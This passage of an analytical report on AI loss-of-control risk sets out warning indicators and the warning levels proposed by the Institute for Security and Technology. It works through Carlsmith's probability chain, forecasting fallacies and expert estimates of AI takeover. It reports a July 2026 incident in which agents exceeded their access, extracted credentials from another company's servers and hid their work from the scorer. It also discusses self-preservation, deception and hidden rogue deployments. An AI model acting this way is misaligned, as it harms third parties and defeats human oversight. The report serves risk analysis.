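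| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people, or working with other AI systems to get round human control | Mixed: contact between agents leaves records, but influence on people may not |
| Deception | Systematically giving people false beliefs | Mixed: people can compare an agent's claims with its logs if the logs are sound |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement | Good: staff can test it with planned shutdowns |
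| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Getting access, permissions or resources beyond set limits | Good: the limits are explicit and breaches often come before harm |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | Poor: it may not appear until the situation is new |
| Model and behaviour drift | Slowly losing alignment as the system is used and updated | Mixed: repeated tests can show it, unless the model recognises them |

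Unauthorised access would have been the most useful of these in 2026. OpenAI dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May, 46 days before agents began extracting login details from Hugging Face's servers. One of its teams saw instances of it at about that time, but the company had no rule for how to respond. Suppose one confirmed case had required OpenAI to stop all similar runs until a senior person understood what had happened. That rule might well have prevented the attack. It would also have stopped a lot of harmless work, and someone would have had to justify that disruption before any attack had happened.

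The Institute for Security and Technology also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, level 3 covers consistent patterns across several real uses, and level 5 means control has broken down and corrections no longer work. In the institute's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), one of the framework's creators says people can still correct course at level 3 but may start to lose that ability at level 4.

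The July attack doesn't fit any one of these levels. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But several indicators appeared together, the agents tried to disguise their work from the scorer, and they damaged another company's systems, all of which suggest level 4. Yet people stopped the agents and rebuilt the servers. The scale combines where something happens, how serious it is and whether people can reverse it, and an incident can rate high on one of these and low on another. To act in time, a company would do better to link a specific action to each indicator than to wait for agreement on the level.

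None of the seven indicators measures dependence on AI, although the institute's researchers expect control to erode gradually. A bank whose agents all behaved perfectly would trigger none of them, even if its staff could no longer process a payment without the agents. The bank could check for this dependence by switching the agents off for a day every few months and recording what stopped working. If the list grew each time, the bank would know it was losing the ability to work without the agents while it could still hire and train people to restore it.

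## How likely is the whole chain?

The chance that all eight steps happen can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, and it is usually much lower. The standard way to estimate it is to take the probability of the first step, multiply it by the probability of the second *if the first has happened*, and continue to the end:

P(1, 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2 if 1) × P(3 if 1 and 2)

The arithmetic is easy, but modest changes to the inputs can move the estimated risk from remote to likely. Many published estimates are close to 10%, but that doesn't mean they agree, because they concern different events over different periods.

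### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies this method to a closely related argument. Carlsmith considered AI systems that outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. He estimated the chance that by 2070 such systems would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

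| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
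| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fourth and fifth figures depend on how people respond. Carlsmith expected quite a few warning shots before any damage on the scale of $1 trillion, so premise 4 holds only if people respond to them badly. He thought the world might still respond effectively at that point, because $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

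In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Someone who thinks that today's best agents already fit his description, and that companies obviously want to build them, can replace the first two figures, 65% and 80%, with 100%. That alone raises the product of all six to 9.9%.

Those four may need to change too. Carlsmith set premise 3 at 40% partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. If the systems arrived after about five years, 60% might be more reasonable, and the total would be 15%.

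### What the multiplication is sensitive to

The next table shows what happens if every step has the same probability.

| Each step | Six steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 66% |
| 90% | 53% | 43% |
| 80% | 26% | 17% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

If one person gives each of six steps an 80% chance and another gives each 90%, they hardly disagree about any step, but the second person's estimate of the overall risk is about twice the first's. Someone who fully accepts the first four steps of the argument about losing control must still multiply the probabilities of the remaining four, which gives 41% if each is 80% likely and 0.2% if each is 20% likely. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

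Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities also gives the wrong answer when the steps share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, and that each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the real chance of all six is about 27%, because they all happen 53% of the time if alignment is hard. Once the first step has happened, alignment is probably hard, so the second step has an 82% chance.

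Several of the eight steps could have a common cause. For example, if training makes models care mainly about pleasing the grader, agents will do things nobody intended (step 4), the tendency may persist from task to task (step 5), and AI monitors with the same training may be worse at catching it (step 8). Anyone estimating step 8 has to assume that the first seven steps have already happened, which would involve a lot of failures.

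A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith treats his figure as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI because, for example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. His figure excludes catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking, such as gradual disempowerment. If the eight-step route had a 5% chance and gradual disempowerment had a separate 3% chance, the total would be nearly 8%.

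### Too many stages, or too good a story

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each. After Trump had passed four of them, the same reasoning would have given him a 25% chance of the nomination, while the odds on prediction markets were 74%.

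Yudkowsky uses the term *multiple-stage fallacy* for underestimating an event's probability by splitting it into stages and multiplying their estimated probabilities. People fail to imagine how much the early stages would change their minds about the later ones, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome. They are also reluctant to assign very high probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. For example, if an event has a 90% chance and requires ten equally likely stages, each must have about a 99% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Someone who never goes above 90% for a stage would give the event at most about a 35% chance.

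Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier stages, and that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. He wanted to see more cases of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy. A comment on the post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who remembered the best forecasters using it all the time. The method seems sound, but it is easy to misuse.

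Carlsmith knew about the problem and tried a version with only three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. The check is weak, as he more or less admits, because he was already used to thinking in six premises and tried to keep his answers consistent.

The opposite mistake is to believe a story because it is detailed. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read a description of a woman called Linda that fit the stereotype of a feminist. Many judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. According to Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy*, statistical training made little difference. In another example, from Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details*, 68% of subjects thought President Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers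 *and* make a particular cut than to support unwed mothers.

Accounts of AI takeover are open to this criticism. The booking system that fails at three in the morning makes the story of the dental software company easier to believe, but it also makes that exact story less likely. Carlsmith felt similarly about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go". Most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI, and he found it hard to correct for that.

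Nobody has measured which bias is stronger here. Multiplying the probabilities is still useful for finding where two people disagree. If one thinks the risk is 5% and the other 10%, and the whole difference comes from premise 3, they can discuss alignment instead of the other premises.

### What the published figures refer to

People in the AI industry call their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe *p(doom)*. In the autumn of 2026, several well-known researchers put theirs at around 10%.

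Christiano's figure is for a takeover within one year. He told Patel that it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions, and that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, he must think that superintelligence arriving that soon would have at least a 30% chance of leading to one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI.

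A few days earlier, in Toronto, Christiano had spoken of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives that figure only for the case in which AI companies take no proactive steps. A steady risk of 10% a year adds up to 27% over three years, so the two statements are compatible if he expects the annual risk to grow or was assuming fewer precautions in Toronto.

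Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", Semafor reports. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

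Survey questions cover still other events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the result of a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, asks experts about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years.

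| Source of the estimate | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | Human extinction | Not specified | About 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | Not specified | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
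| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI-related catastrophe, if AI progresses rapidly by 2030 | By 2100 | Median 10% |

Spread evenly, Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, and the institute's 10% by 2100 is about 0.14% a year. Christiano's 10% implies a yearly risk roughly ten times Hubinger's and 70 times the institute's. The estimates also cover different events. People could survive a takeover, and a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity might leave the rest in control.

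Even careful readers mix these up. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger's ten-year estimate correctly but then describes it as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, which would more than double the annual risk. Her main complaint, that 10% sounds like a measurement but no data set produced it, is fair. But the same is true of most forecasts of events that have never happened, including forecasts that the risk is zero.

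The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. Half the researchers in 2023 said 5% or less, and a minority with much higher answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly different version of the question, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the 2023 question. The median was 10.0%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. Almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. The models learned from much of the same human writing, so their answers provide little independent evidence about the risk.

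In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Seven answered zero. Among the others, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

The newest survey of AI researchers, from November 2026, found that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This can't be converted into a probability, because someone who thinks the risk is 2% might want to stop, while someone who thinks it is 20% might want to go on so that a rival doesn't get there first.

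### Where the disagreement lies

Experts differ so widely on loss of control partly because they don't know how capable AI will become. Bengio and colleagues think progress until 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Cotra told Wiblin that people who expect a bigger boost to research from AI tend to think it is more dangerous.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about more than speed. They differ on the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, but Patel found that they also disagree about how well AI systems would treat people if the systems vastly outnumbered and outthought them. They differed on how reassuring it is that current models mostly seem nice.

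In the last column of the table below, "facts" means researchers could settle the matter by studying existing systems and how people use them. "Forecast" means the answer depends on what happens next, and "definition" means people are partly using the same words for different things.

| Step | Researchers who accept it | Researchers who doubt it | Kind of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Longer tasks | METR: task horizons have recently doubled every few months | Naam: agents lag far behind on real work, and the gap is growing | Facts |
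| 2. More authority | Anthropic: experienced users let agents do more without approval | Narayanan: most organisations will take decades to adapt and have reasons to keep control | Forecast |
| 3. Thinner oversight | Anthropic's own test: people approved 86% of dangerous commands | Anthropic: experienced users step in more often, and automatic checks catch most dangerous commands | Facts, and a definition: whether one model checking another counts as oversight |
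| 4. Unintended behaviour | Højmark and colleagues: training can teach models to please the grader | Hardly anyone, though Hägele and colleagues expect more random errors than consistent pursuit of wrong goals | Facts, about the cause |
| 5. Lasting aims | Cotra: the July agents' motives were much closer to those of a takeover than earlier cheating | Misra: they did what training had rewarded. Belrose and Pope: scheming is very unlikely to arise by itself | Facts, and a definition: what counts as an aim |
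| 6. A foothold | Cotra: agents may be able to set up a hidden rogue deployment by about the end of February 2027 | Steckler: agents could not defeat armed forces whose equipment is mostly offline | Forecast |
| 7. Faster AI development | Kokotajlo: AI will more likely than not fully automate AI research in 2027 | Erdil: full automation will probably take until about 2040 | Forecast |
| 8. Failed correction | Yudkowsky and Soares: the solution has to work the first time AI is able to overpower humanity | Davidson: people could use truthful AI to warn them and to improve alignment | Forecast |
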